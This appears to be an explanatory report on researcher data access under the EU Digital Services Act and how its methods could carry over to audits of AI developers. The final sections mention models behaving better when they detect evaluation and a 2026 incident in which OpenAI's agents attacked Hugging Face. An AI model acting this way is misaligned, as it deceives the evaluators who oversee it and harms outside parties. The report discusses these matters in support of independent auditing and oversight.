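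The team applies through an online portal, where it must describe the data and explain why the study needs them and for how long. Six weeks of test records without names would be much easier to justify than every teenager's viewing history since 2020. If the data are also available from another source, the team must explain why that source is inadequate. Evidence such as Bekavac and Mayer's measurements of how much the official research interfaces leave out could help.

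Each applicant must submit proof of affiliation, such as an employment contract, and a declaration of independence from commercial interests. The application must name the funders and the amounts they gave. If it asks for personal data, it must also state the legal basis under the GDPR for using it and assess the risks to the people concerned. According to Bruns's notes, applicants must also meet ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security.

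The team can apply to the coordinator in its own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, where the coordinator is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply in their own country, because the regulator expects many applications. The home coordinator makes only an initial assessment, but the Irish regulator makes the decision and accepts documents only in English or Irish.

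The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to approve the application or explain its refusal. It can take longer if it gives a reason and a new date, and the regulation sets no limit on the extension. The coordinator may consult data protection authorities and independent experts.

If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a reasoned request, a formal demand that describes the data and gives the dates on which access must start and end. The request sets the conditions of access, such as whether the researchers must work in a secure processing environment. The company may suggest conditions in its data catalogue, but the coordinator decides. A summary of each reasoned request appears on the portal. The regulation does not require coordinators to publish refusals, so later applicants may not learn why earlier applications were refused.

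The regulation also largely settles the GDPR dispute that delayed the Facebook dataset. Under the regulation, Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation, which is one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits a company to process personal data. A company therefore needs no other ground to provide the data required by a reasoned request. It must still follow the rest of the GDPR, and the researchers need a legal basis of their own.

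### How a company can object

The company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request, and Article 40 allows two grounds. The company can argue that it does not have access to the data, perhaps because it never recorded them or they are encrypted. Or it can argue that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, either another means of access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

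When a company cites security or secrecy, the coordinator has to consider how well the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions in the request already reduce the risk. The video platform might object that its test results reveal how it develops new features, and offer the average number of self-harm videos per teenager in each group instead. The team could use those averages to find out whether autoplay increased exposure overall, but not whether a small number of vulnerable teenagers saw most of the extra videos, so it would have good reason to insist on individual records in a secure workspace.

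A company that loses can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, can be extended |
| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
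| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and company | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Coordinator and company | 40 working days |
| Deliver the data | Company | Date set in the request |

If every step takes the maximum time without an extension, the process takes nearly eight months before the data is delivered. Either side can also go to court at any point during mediation. In a briefing on the legal news site Mondaq, the law firm Matheson warns that companies that think a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to act quickly to challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law.

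The company must notify the coordinator within three working days of giving access. The regulation does not require anyone to check that the data are complete, so a company could meet every deadline and still omit data, as Facebook did with its US users. Researchers would be wise to ask in their application for totals to check the data against.

### The first year of applications

By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, coordinators had received 49 applications. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), most were for data from social media platforms, and they mainly concerned illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission and a group of coordinators met the companies that day to prepare for the first reasoned requests. The companies described their work on catalogues, and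 everyone promised to cooperate.

No researcher had yet obtained access. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official thought regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start. The Commission said all 49 applications were under assessment, although the Irish regulator had rejected at least one of them in February.

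Four months later, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any applications. They should have decided all 49 applications, or told the applicants to expect a delay, by around 10 September, which was 80 working days after the May meeting and a few days before Weller's talk. No approval seems to have become public since.

So the later stages are almost certainly untested. A company can ask for an amendment only after it receives a reasoned request, so nobody yet knows how broadly companies will define a trade secret or how firmly coordinators will respond.

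Companies have gone to court to challenge their designation as very large platforms, which makes them subject to Article 40. According to Peers, the EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon, which have both appealed, and one by the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026.

### A rejected request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, gives the most detailed account of a decision. It is a post for the DSA Observatory, which follows how the law works in practice. The two belonged to a team of one legal scholar and two computer scientists at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have unfairly helped some candidates. The European Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks.

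The team asked for both public and non-public data. The public data, such as posts with particular hashtags or from particular accounts, were hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's research interface. The non-public data included records of how people reshared posts outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The team hoped to use the data to measure how paid political content spread, whether the people behind it disclosed the payments, and how TikTok moderated it.

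The researchers applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not:

- proved its status as researchers, because it submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish;
- said enough about its independence from commercial interests;
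- shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and the time periods it asked for;
- explained what it would publish and how that would fit with data protection.

The two remaining criteria are disclosure of funding and a connection to systemic risk. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted the subject as suitable and rejected the application because of how the team had documented it.

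The researchers mostly blamed themselves. They had prepared the application like a research grant proposal, where academics largely persuade other academics. They concluded that an Article 40 application is a legal procedure, in which a public authority must be able to defend its decision in court. They had expected Dutch law to apply because they filed in the Netherlands, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion and Irish law governed the decision. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and treating the application as the institution's own. If several universities take part, they may need contracts that settle who is liable for a data breach.

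Goanta and Iamnitchi also thought they had applied too early. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the rejection. Goanta and Iamnitchi warned that incomplete applications waste the time of a regulator that already has a long queue.

The team is probably too hard on itself. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work, so they knew far more about it than most applicants. If such a team could fail five criteria, the requirements were not clear enough. Some of the faults also look easy to fix. Irish law lets the regulator ask for more information before it decides, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), and a request for translations would have dealt with the first objection. Weak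 security plans are a better reason for refusal, given what Kogan did with Facebook users' data. Bruns noted that by September coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. This should prevent some avoidable rejections, but it also makes the process longer.

### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. A third of the fine was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The rest was for other breaches, including X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive.

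The Commission's reasons became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision and called it evidence of censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) covers the parts on research. Marsh and Seiling both work for organisations that campaign for or monitor data access, and X had refused data to Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch. But most of what they report comes from the Commission's evidence, which includes X's internal documents.

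For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who handled applications, all part-time. They sometimes took more than a month to answer, while X gave applicants two weeks to reply to its questions. X would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

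X also read the law narrowly. It turned down researchers outside the EU and demanded that projects deal "directly and exclusively" with risks in the EU. A project comparing election manipulation in EU and non-EU countries would have failed that test. X based its reading on the word "solely" in Article 40(12), which permits researchers to use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. The Commission replied that the word limits what researchers do with the data. A study of elections worldwide can still contribute to understanding the risks in Europe. The Commission's reading is more convincing, because researchers often need a comparison with other countries to tell whether something in the EU is unusual.

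The Commission also ruled that X could not charge qualified researchers for access or forbid them to scrape (automatically collect) public posts from the site. Researchers do not need X's prior permission to scrape, but they must be able to protect the data, and X may block them until they show that they qualify. The Commission found X in breach on every point except the length of the access it provided. It gave X until mid-April 2026 to present a plan for correcting the problems.

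X and Elon Musk have asked the General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the case is the first challenge to a penalty under the Act to reach that court. The department objects that the Commission acted beyond its territory and held Musk and his other companies responsible for a service they do not provide. A Commission spokesman said the Commission had plenty of evidence and would defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

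The US arguments are about who is liable, so the court could accept them and annul the decision without considering whether X treated researchers lawfully. Other companies would then still not know how the court interprets Article 40(12), which matters to several of them. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give adequate access to public data. AliExpress had by then avoided a decision by making binding commitments.

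The case also shows that enforcement is slow for an individual researcher, since more than two years passed between the duty taking effect and the fine. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency advises researchers to report a company's refusal to a coordinator or the Commission, but the Commission looks for a pattern of violations and will not rule on single cases. According to Peers, the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a company for breaking the Act.

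### Secrecy, security and the cost of applying

Companies objected to Article 40 partly because researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly, and they wanted researchers to be accountable for any misuse. Weller replied that platforms sell data themselves. This is a strong reply to X, which gave researchers access equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, and so had little basis for calling those posts too sensitive to share. The reply is much weaker for viewing histories and unreleased product tests, unless companies sell those too.

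A secure workspace deals with many of the remaining worries, but it cannot protect confidential information that the findings themselves reveal. For example, if the Dutch team had received TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines and published a detailed account of what moderators overlook, people spreading hidden political advertising could have used it to avoid detection. The team could have reported how consistently TikTok applied its rules without publishing the rules, but the work would then have been hard for other researchers to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that research this sensitive may need new forms of peer review.

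Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this gap by treating data as ready-made, anonymous, aggregated figures. This reading would exclude most of what makes Article 40(4) valuable, and it conflicts with the regulation's examples, which include individual users' histories and documentation of moderation decisions. A company that used it to contest a reasoned request would therefore have a weak case for withholding viewing histories and a somewhat better one for withholding internal policy documents.

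Researchers complain most about the work involved. A study that compares three platforms needs three applications. Large universities have lawyers and security specialists who can help, though Goanta and Iamnitchi doubt that many researchers can reach them easily. Small institutions may not have such staff. Journalists and campaign groups outside research organisations cannot apply for non-public data, however well they would protect the data. The delay is also a problem when funding or a doctoral position lasts only three or four years.

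It is reasonable to require some of this work for access to intimate records, and most of it would take less effort if institutions shared it. GESIS, the German social science institute where Weller works, has started to advise applicants and is preparing a public monitor of the companies' data catalogues. The coordinators are writing guidance together. These efforts do not add staff at the Irish regulator, which has to decide most of the applications.

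## What a secure processing environment has to do

The European Commission's 2025 regulation takes its definition of a secure processing environment from the EU's Data Governance Act. The definition covers a physical or virtual workspace and the organisational rules around it. The provider must be able to "determine and supervise all data processing actions", including what researchers display, store, download, export and calculate. A well-defended server therefore doesn't qualify if nobody controls what leaves it. This supervision also lets the provider see the research closely, which matters when the provider is the company under study.

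No approval under Article 40(4) seems to be public, so the practical evidence comes from public-sector workspaces and those that Meta and TikTok offer for studying public posts.

### What the law asks of the operator

The coordinator decides case by case how researchers get the data. It can let the company send the data to the researchers' own storage, or require a secure environment if the data are too sensitive for that. No type of data automatically requires a secure environment. The coordinator has to consider the risks to users, the company's secrets, the researchers' security training and their plans for destroying the data. It must also make sure the environment lets the researchers achieve their research goals.

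The company or a third party can operate the environment. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation, the coordinator must obtain documents attesting that the operator:

- sets conditions of access that minimise the risk of anyone reading, copying, changing or removing data without permission;
- gives each researcher a unique account that opens only the data in the reasoned request;
- keeps logs of who had access, for as long as it takes to verify and audit all the processing;
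- provides enough computing power for the project;
- monitors whether these measures work.

The list doesn't mention who checks results before they leave the environment, by what criteria or how quickly. Health data have more detailed guidance in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026), which sets out technical, functional and security requirements for the environments that will hold European health records. Until platform data have equivalent guidance, coordinators can fill the gap through reasoned requests, which may impose technical, legal and organisational conditions.

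Article 15 requires the company to supply whatever researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks, changelogs and descriptions of how its systems fit together. If a document would expose a significant weakness in the service, the company must tell the coordinator and, where possible, suggest other information instead.

The company also may not limit standard analytical tools, or set its own rules for storing and deleting data, in ways that could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request explicitly mentions those limits. A workspace with a fixed list of software is therefore lawful if the coordinator wrote that restriction into the request, so researchers would be wise to name the software they need when they apply.

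### A working session

Suppose the coordinator approves the Dutch team's study of autoplay and self-harm videos, and requires a secure environment.

A secure processing environment has to check each researcher's identity. Each researcher logs in with a personal account, probably confirmed by a code on a phone. This makes it harder for an outsider to get in with a stolen password and links every log entry to one person. But a new doctoral student cannot start work on a supervisor's account and may have to wait for approval. Meta also limits teams' flexibility by requiring everyone under one lead researcher to use the same computing platform, even for separate projects, according to its *Secure computing platforms*.

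**Import.** The team brings in its code, a list of Dutch slang for self-harm and a program that classifies videos. The operator checks these files for malicious software and for outside data that could identify users, such as a list of names with the times of each person's public comments. Checking takes time, and the operator may never admit some tools. LetzData's *Secure Processing Environment* describes Luxembourg's public environment, which comes with preconfigured tools and preselected software libraries. A team whose classifier needs a missing library would have to rewrite it or ask for an exception. A complete ban on outside data would be hard to justify for platform research, because the 2025 regulation is meant to let researchers combine sources.

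Researchers analyse the real records on a remote desktop but cannot copy them to their own computers. This prevents them from taking a file away, as Kogan did, but not from photographing the screen. A guarded room would make photography harder, but researchers would have to travel there for every session. The Data Governance Act lets public bodies require such a room only if remote access would endanger other people's rights or interests.

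The study may be impossible without enough computing power. If the team has two million different videos to classify and each takes one second, the job takes 23 days on one processor. With 24 processors it takes about a day, so the team has time to correct a mistake and run it again.

The log of all this activity helps an investigator trace a leak and may deter people from leaking. The operator may also be able to use it to see every hypothesis the team tried and abandoned.

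**Output check and export.** The researchers put a finished table in an outgoing folder. A person or program checks whether the table could reveal anything about an individual, then releases it, rejects it or asks for changes. The researchers cannot put the table in a paper or show it to a colleague outside the project until it is released.

**Deletion.** Access ends on the date in the reasoned request. If the request calls for it, the operator then deletes the researchers' working copy so that nobody can steal it later. The team can't run any tests that a journal reviewer asks for after that date, so an application should request access that lasts through peer review.

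### Exact records and the output check

Unlike differential privacy, a secure environment sets no mathematical limit on what a result can reveal. Researchers may see exact records, so users' privacy depends on careful vetting of researchers, their compliance with the rules, useful logs and competent output checks. The environment also cannot stop a researcher who recognises a neighbour's viewing history from remembering it.

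Statistical offices commonly refuse to release a figure that rests on fewer than about ten people. This rule is easy to apply to one table but can fail across several. Suppose the team exports a table showing that 25 teenagers saw an average of 40 self-harm videos each. A week later it exports the average for the same group without one teenager who had closed an account, and the remaining 24 saw an average of 20. Both figures pass the rule. But the first group saw 1,000 videos in total and the second saw 480, so the missing teenager must have seen 520.

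To catch this, the checker has to compare each new table with every earlier one, including those that other teams exported from the same data. Differential privacy would add noise to both averages, hiding the effect of the missing teenager, and its privacy budget would limit repeated questions.

Other outputs are harder to judge. A maximum describes one person, and so does each dot on a chart that shows every user. A machine-learning model trained on viewing histories may have memorised parts of them, and a checker cannot tell by reading its millions of parameters. An operator can add noise to exports as extra protection, but researchers then lose some of the accuracy that was the main reason for using a workspace.

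A checker could also block an embarrassing result by calling it a company secret. Under the Data Governance Act, public bodies that let outsiders reuse protected data they hold can prohibit results that endanger other people's rights and interests, but they must give reasons the researcher can understand. The platform regulation has no equivalent rule for results, so a coordinator should write one into the reasoned request, with a deadline for each check and somebody outside the company to hear appeals.

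### What Meta and TikTok provide

Researchers open Meta's Secure Research Environment in an ordinary web browser and write Python or R code in an online notebook to query the Meta Content Library, a collection of public posts. Computing is free, and software reviews some types of export automatically. This should shorten the wait for simple tables, though a program that checks each file separately could miss a subtraction like the one above. Researchers can also reach the same data through the SOMAR Virtual Data Enclave, which belongs to a social media archive at the University of Michigan.

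TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment is closer to remote execution than to a workspace. TikTok's *Getting Started* describes two stages. Researchers first test queries on random samples of public data, up to 5,000 records a day. They then submit a script to run on all the public data, and TikTok checks that the results are aggregated. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, says permitted results include averages, regression coefficients and word clouds.

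The samples are too small to study anything rare. If one political video in 5,000 contains a hidden advertisement, a day's sample will include about one such video. Collecting 100 examples would take more than three months, and that is still few for building a reliable classifier.

Mistakes are also slow to correct. KInIT's *Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)* reports that manual review of a script takes days or weeks, and that researchers get little explanation of rejections and no error logs. If every review took a week and a script needed four corrections, the team would wait five weeks for its first usable result.

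Such delays are especially damaging before an election. The campaign group Democracy Reporting International got access in January 2025 and explored using the environment to monitor the German election in February. In *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion*, published by Tech Policy Press, the group and AI Forensics call both this environment and TikTok's research interface dysfunctional and restrictive. TikTok reserves the interface for academics, so civil society organisations can use only the environment.

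Both groups want wider access, so they are not neutral, but TikTok's own guide confirms the small samples and the restriction to aggregated results. These precautions would be reasonable for private viewing histories but are much harder to defend for posts that anyone with the app can read. Some control over bulk copies still makes sense, since a copy can preserve posts that users later delete, but that does not justify stopping researchers from reading the posts they are counting. Democracy Reporting International (2025) has asked the European Commission to review whether Meta's and TikTok's methods of access are proportionate.

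Results from these environments are also hard for others to reproduce. A reader who sees only a table of averages cannot check how the researchers classified a particular video. Another team would need its own access, and by then users might have deleted some of the posts. The operator can help by keeping a frozen copy of the data and software and letting other approved researchers rerun the code inside the environment.

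### Who should run the environment

The regulation doesn't specify who pays for the environment or who is liable if data leak from it. The operator, the company and the researchers' institution would have to settle both by contract, within the limits of the GDPR. The table compares the likely results for three kinds of operator.

| | Platform | University | Neutral public body or archive |
|---|---|---|---|
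| **Who sees the research plan?** | The company, through the code and logs | University staff | The body's staff |
| **Who can delay results?** | The company | The university's checkers | The body's checkers |
| **Who can verify the data?** | Only the company can compare them with the original logs | Approved researchers can recheck the delivered copy, but not the original logs | The same, and staff can compare deliveries to different teams |
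| **Who pays and is liable?** | Probably the company pays, and it has most to answer for if its system leaks | The university or its funders pay, and it takes on much of the risk | Taxpayers or users' fees pay, and the body takes on much of the risk |

A company that knows what a study is looking for could alter the data before handing them over. Researchers objected for this reason when the European Commission's draft rules required applicants to include an abstract of their project. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, report that the final version reduced what applicants must disclose. A reasoned request has to give the company only a summary with the topic and the data requested, along with the conditions of access. But if the company also runs the processing environment, it can work out most of the study plan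 from the researchers' code. No platform is known to have done this, but an audit should not depend on the company it examines choosing not to.

Hosting the environment at a university keeps the code away from the company, but the university benefits when its staff publish, so its checkers might be lenient with them. Many universities also lack the equipment and expertise to protect such sensitive data. Seiling and colleagues therefore propose using established institutions, including data archives and the organisations that already store genetic data for the life sciences. These could serve many universities, and an archive could keep the data so that a second team could replicate a study without a new request to the platform. Seiling and colleagues also want several such institutions, so that a lawsuit or closure at one does not end everyone's research.

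Data moved to a neutral body may still be incomplete. Seiling and colleagues suggest a shared service to check what companies deliver, but the service would need reference totals from the original logs.

TikTok describes a form of remote execution that can solve part of this problem. A sealed virtual machine runs the researchers' code and issues a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the program behind the result. Researchers can then check that nobody changed the program, even if the company controls the service. But the attestation doesn't cover how the company prepared the data, so it would have been just as valid for Facebook's table with half the US users missing.

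For private histories, a neutral operator seems the best choice. If the data are too large or too sensitive to leave the company, the coordinator could have the company supply the computers and an independent body keep the logs and check the outputs. The company might still be able to monitor its own machines, but it could no longer hold back a finding by delaying an export.

### Choosing access for 100,000 viewing histories

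Suppose the Dutch team wants six weeks of viewing histories for 100,000 teenagers. At 200 videos a day, each history has 8,400 entries, and the dataset has 840 million. The team wants to know whether autoplay increases average exposure to self-harm videos, and whether it draws a few teenagers into long runs of them.

A transfer would be the most convenient option because the team could use any software, add its own survey data with the participants' consent, and answer a reviewer's questions without asking anyone to reopen a workspace. But removing the names would hardly protect the teenagers. If a typical video reached one in 1,000 of them, about 100 would have seen it. If they chose videos independently, on average only about 0.1 others would have seen any two of the videos that a given teenager watched. Real tastes overlap, so a classmate might need to know a few more than two of a teenager's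 videos to find the other 8,000 or so. The university would also have to prove that it could keep the file safe, a requirement that Goanta and Iamnitchi's team failed to meet for less intimate data.

Remote execution with noise would answer some of the questions very well. The regulation leaves room for it by allowing forms of access other than transfers and secure environments. The team could count the teenagers for whom self-harm videos made up at least 5% of viewing. As in the LinkedIn example, noise with an ε of 0.1 would usually leave the answer within 30 of the true figure, an error of at most about 3% if the true count were 1,000. Here the noise would hide a teenager's entire history, because the query counts each teenager only once. The team could also compare this count for users with and without autoplay.

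Differential privacy is a much worse fit for the long runs. If only 40 teenagers had them, an error of 30 would make the count useless. The team would also have to decide what counts as a run without seeing any real ones. Fifty exploratory queries at an ε of 0.1 each would add up to an ε of 5, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of about 150 depending on whether one teenager is in the data.

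In a workspace, the team could read the sequences and find out what they mean. It might discover that many of the longest runs came from phones left playing overnight. It could then exclude those, count the rest exactly and export a total of 40, which meets a minimum of ten.

The controlled workspace is therefore the best choice for this study, preferably with a neutral operator. The teenagers' names and account numbers should be removed before the researchers log in. If the team only wanted the average effect of autoplay, remote execution would be enough and would expose less data. Remote execution would also suit a regulator that wanted to repeat the count every month, once the researchers had worked out how to recognise a run. A transfer would make sense only for a much smaller research output, such as weekly totals for large groups of users.

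## Carrying these methods over to audits of AI developers

An AI developer's chat logs resemble a platform's viewing histories. Both are intimate and come from millions of people, and most questions about them concern large groups. But an auditor may also need to examine a model's training text and the developer's internal test results and incident records. The auditor may even need the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Social media researchers have little experience with such material. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilot, for example, covered logs but no ranking models.

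The table matches each kind of material to the method that suits it best.

| Material | Question an auditor might ask | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often does the chatbot give harmful advice? | Remote execution with noise, plus a secure workspace for reading a sample | Some users may be missing |
| Training data | Does it contain the questions later used to test the model? | Remote execution that returns a count | The developer may search the wrong version |
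| Model weights | How easily could someone remove the safeguards by retraining the model? | Secure workspace or sealed hardware | The copy may differ from the model in use |
| Internal test results | Did the developer report every test it ran? | Secure workspace | Unfavourable runs may be missing |
| Incident records | What went wrong, and when did managers know? | Secure workspace and interviews | Staff may have written little down |

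A protected dataset like Facebook's could provide regular public statistics on how people use a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to an audit because the developer would choose its columns before anyone knew what the auditor suspected.

An auditor searching training data has secrets to protect too, a problem that social media researchers did not have. If the auditor submits 500 test questions as plain text, the developer could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless. The auditor could instead submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each question, from which the developer cannot easily work out the wording. The program would compare these with fingerprints of the training text and return the number of matches. It would find only exact copies and miss questions that had been reworded or translated.

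Test results and incident records are few, and their meaning depends on detail, so an auditor usually has to read them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave an example in its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which also received non-public material, found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An auditor who could only query a finished table of yes and no answers would have got the same wrong count. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It thought the report itself did not establish the conclusion.

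### Hiding a user and hiding a model

Differential privacy works on chat logs because the answer to a question about a million conversations hardly depends on any one person. It does not carry over to questions about a single model, because the answer then depends entirely on the model it would need to protect.

A model might give dangerous help in response to 60 of 100 test requests. To hide the model the way differential privacy hides a user, the published score would have to be almost as likely if the model had helped with none of the requests, or with all of them. Swapping one model for another can change the score by up to 100, so with an ε of 1, Laplace noise would need a scale of 100. Its standard deviation would be about 141, which would make a score between 0 and 100 meaningless. Much less noise would hide the result of any single request, which changes the score by only 1, but it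 would not hide the model's overall performance, which is what the developer wants to keep secret.

A model's billions of weights work together, unlike the records of billions of people. Adding enough noise to conceal the weights would produce a different and worse model that nobody uses.

Training data fall somewhere between logs and weights. Noise can hide whether one person's forum post is among a billion documents, but not that 30% of the text is computer code, if the auditor needs that figure. A competitor might be more interested in that figure than in any single document. Developers have to protect secrets of this kind by controlling who sees the evidence and what those people publish.

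### An audit of a million conversations

Suppose a developer's log holds 1,000,000 conversations, and the chatbot gave harmful advice in 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1%. The log includes at most 10 conversations from any user, so one person can change the harmful count by no more than 10. For an ε of 1, the Laplace noise needs a scale of 10, with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14, which is 1.4% of the harmful count. The guarantee covers everything a person contributed to the log, so it is stronger than the action-level privacy in Facebook's dataset.

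Now suppose the log omits an equally large group, such as business customers whose contracts forbid the developer to keep their conversations. This group had another million conversations, with half the logged rate of harm, so 500 were harmful. The true rate across both groups is 1,500 in 2,000,000, or 0.075%, so the audit's figure of 0.1% is 33% too high. If the missing group had twice the logged rate of harm, the audit's figure would be 33% too low.

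The omission causes an error more than twenty times as large as the noise does, and removing the noise would not reduce it. An auditor could spend months persuading the developer to raise ε from 1 to 2, which would cut the typical error from 1.4% to 0.7%, without noticing that half the conversations were missing. Such omissions can be accidental, as happened with Facebook's missing US users. The auditor should therefore first check that the data are complete, by asking how many conversations took place through each product and comparing the totals with a separate source, such as billing records.

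Unlike people who study a platform's internal logs, chatbot auditors can plant test records without the company's help, because anybody can open an account. An auditor could open 20 accounts for each way of reaching the model, hold 10 conversations on each account and include the same odd phrase in every conversation. A query for the phrase should then return a count of 200 for each route, give or take the noise. A count near zero would show that the route is missing from the log. This check is better at catching accidental omissions than deliberate ones, because the developer reads the query and could add the missing rows before running it.

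Deciding which conversations are harmful is another source of error. Nobody can read a million conversations, so a program has to classify them. Suppose 1,000 are harmful and the program catches them all, but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. That adds 999 false alarms and doubles the count. The auditor cannot discover this from mock data, so someone has to read a random sample of the flagged conversations in a secure workspace. A sample of 400 would let the auditor estimate the proportion of false alarms to within about five percentage points, and therefore the number of harmful conversations to within about 10%. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the program had overlooked 100 harmful conversations, a random sample of 400 unflagged ones would have only a 4% chance of including any.

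The limit of 10 conversations per user also hides concentrated misuse, since a user who had 300 harmful conversations counts as having at most 10. The auditor can avoid this problem by asking how many accounts had more than 50 harmful conversations, provided the developer runs that query on the log before applying the limit. One user changes the answer by at most 1, so the noise would have a standard deviation of only 1.4.

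Repeating the audit requires adding more noise to each count to keep the same overall level of privacy. If the developer wants to keep the total ε at 1 over a year of monthly counts, each count gets an ε of 1/12 and the noise rises to about 170. That is a 17% error in a monthly count of 1,000, which may be too large to show whether the chatbot is improving.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

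Logs record what a system did for real users, but an auditor who tests a copy of a model has to show that the company is running the same model. The *OpenMined* case study warns that the copy and the model in use can become different over time, and that the auditor may need a lot of computing power and engineering time to get the copy working.

A fingerprint can also help auditors check that the public service runs the model they audited. The developer calculates a short code from the weights of the audited copy, and the code changes if anybody alters a single weight. The servers that run the public service would have to produce a signed report containing the same code. Unless those servers have hardware that can issue such reports, the auditor has to trust the developer's claim that the weights match. A model with identical weights can behave differently if the developer changes its hidden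 instructions, its filters or the tools it can use, so the audit has to specify all of these.

An easier check is to send the same requests to the audited copy and, through ordinary accounts, to the public version. If the copy refuses 99% of 500 dangerous requests and the public version refuses 95%, the gap is nearly four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that they differ. Matching results would be weaker evidence that the two are the same, since a difference might appear only with requests that the auditor did not try.

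Even the right model may pick up clues that it is being evaluated and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this evaluation awareness as one reason tests of a finished model are not enough. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, adds that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

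Apollo's argument is sound, although Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was already preparing to do embedded evaluation when it published the argument. The technical methods are therefore limited in what they can do. A fingerprint can prove that the auditor tested the right model, but not that the model will continue to behave well outside the test. For that, auditors need records of what the model did in training and in ordinary use, preferably with its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering).

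### A trial with sealed hardware

OpenMined has tried its approach on AI models as well as recommender logs. Beers and Toner describe a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot addressed a case in which the developer did not want to release its weights and the institute did not want to reveal its questions about dangerous biology.

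The partners used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Both sides first agree on a program to put the questions to the model and calculate a score. After each side checks the hardware's signed report on that program, one sends the encrypted model and the other sends the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts them only for that program, and both sides receive only the score.

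The partners tried this with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a published collection of biology questions. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but because the model was already public, it did not test whether a company would trust the hardware with its most valuable model. Enclaves also suit a fixed test much better than an open-ended investigation, because both sides would have to approve each new program. An evaluator who gets a strange score will want to read the answers, change the questions and try again.

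In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators work on their premises instead.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had already tested this kind of access on a smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

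In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI then published seven principles for assessors. In one, OpenAI asks them to allow time for a problem to be fixed before they publish it.

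Both companies offered less in negotiations than they had promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work.

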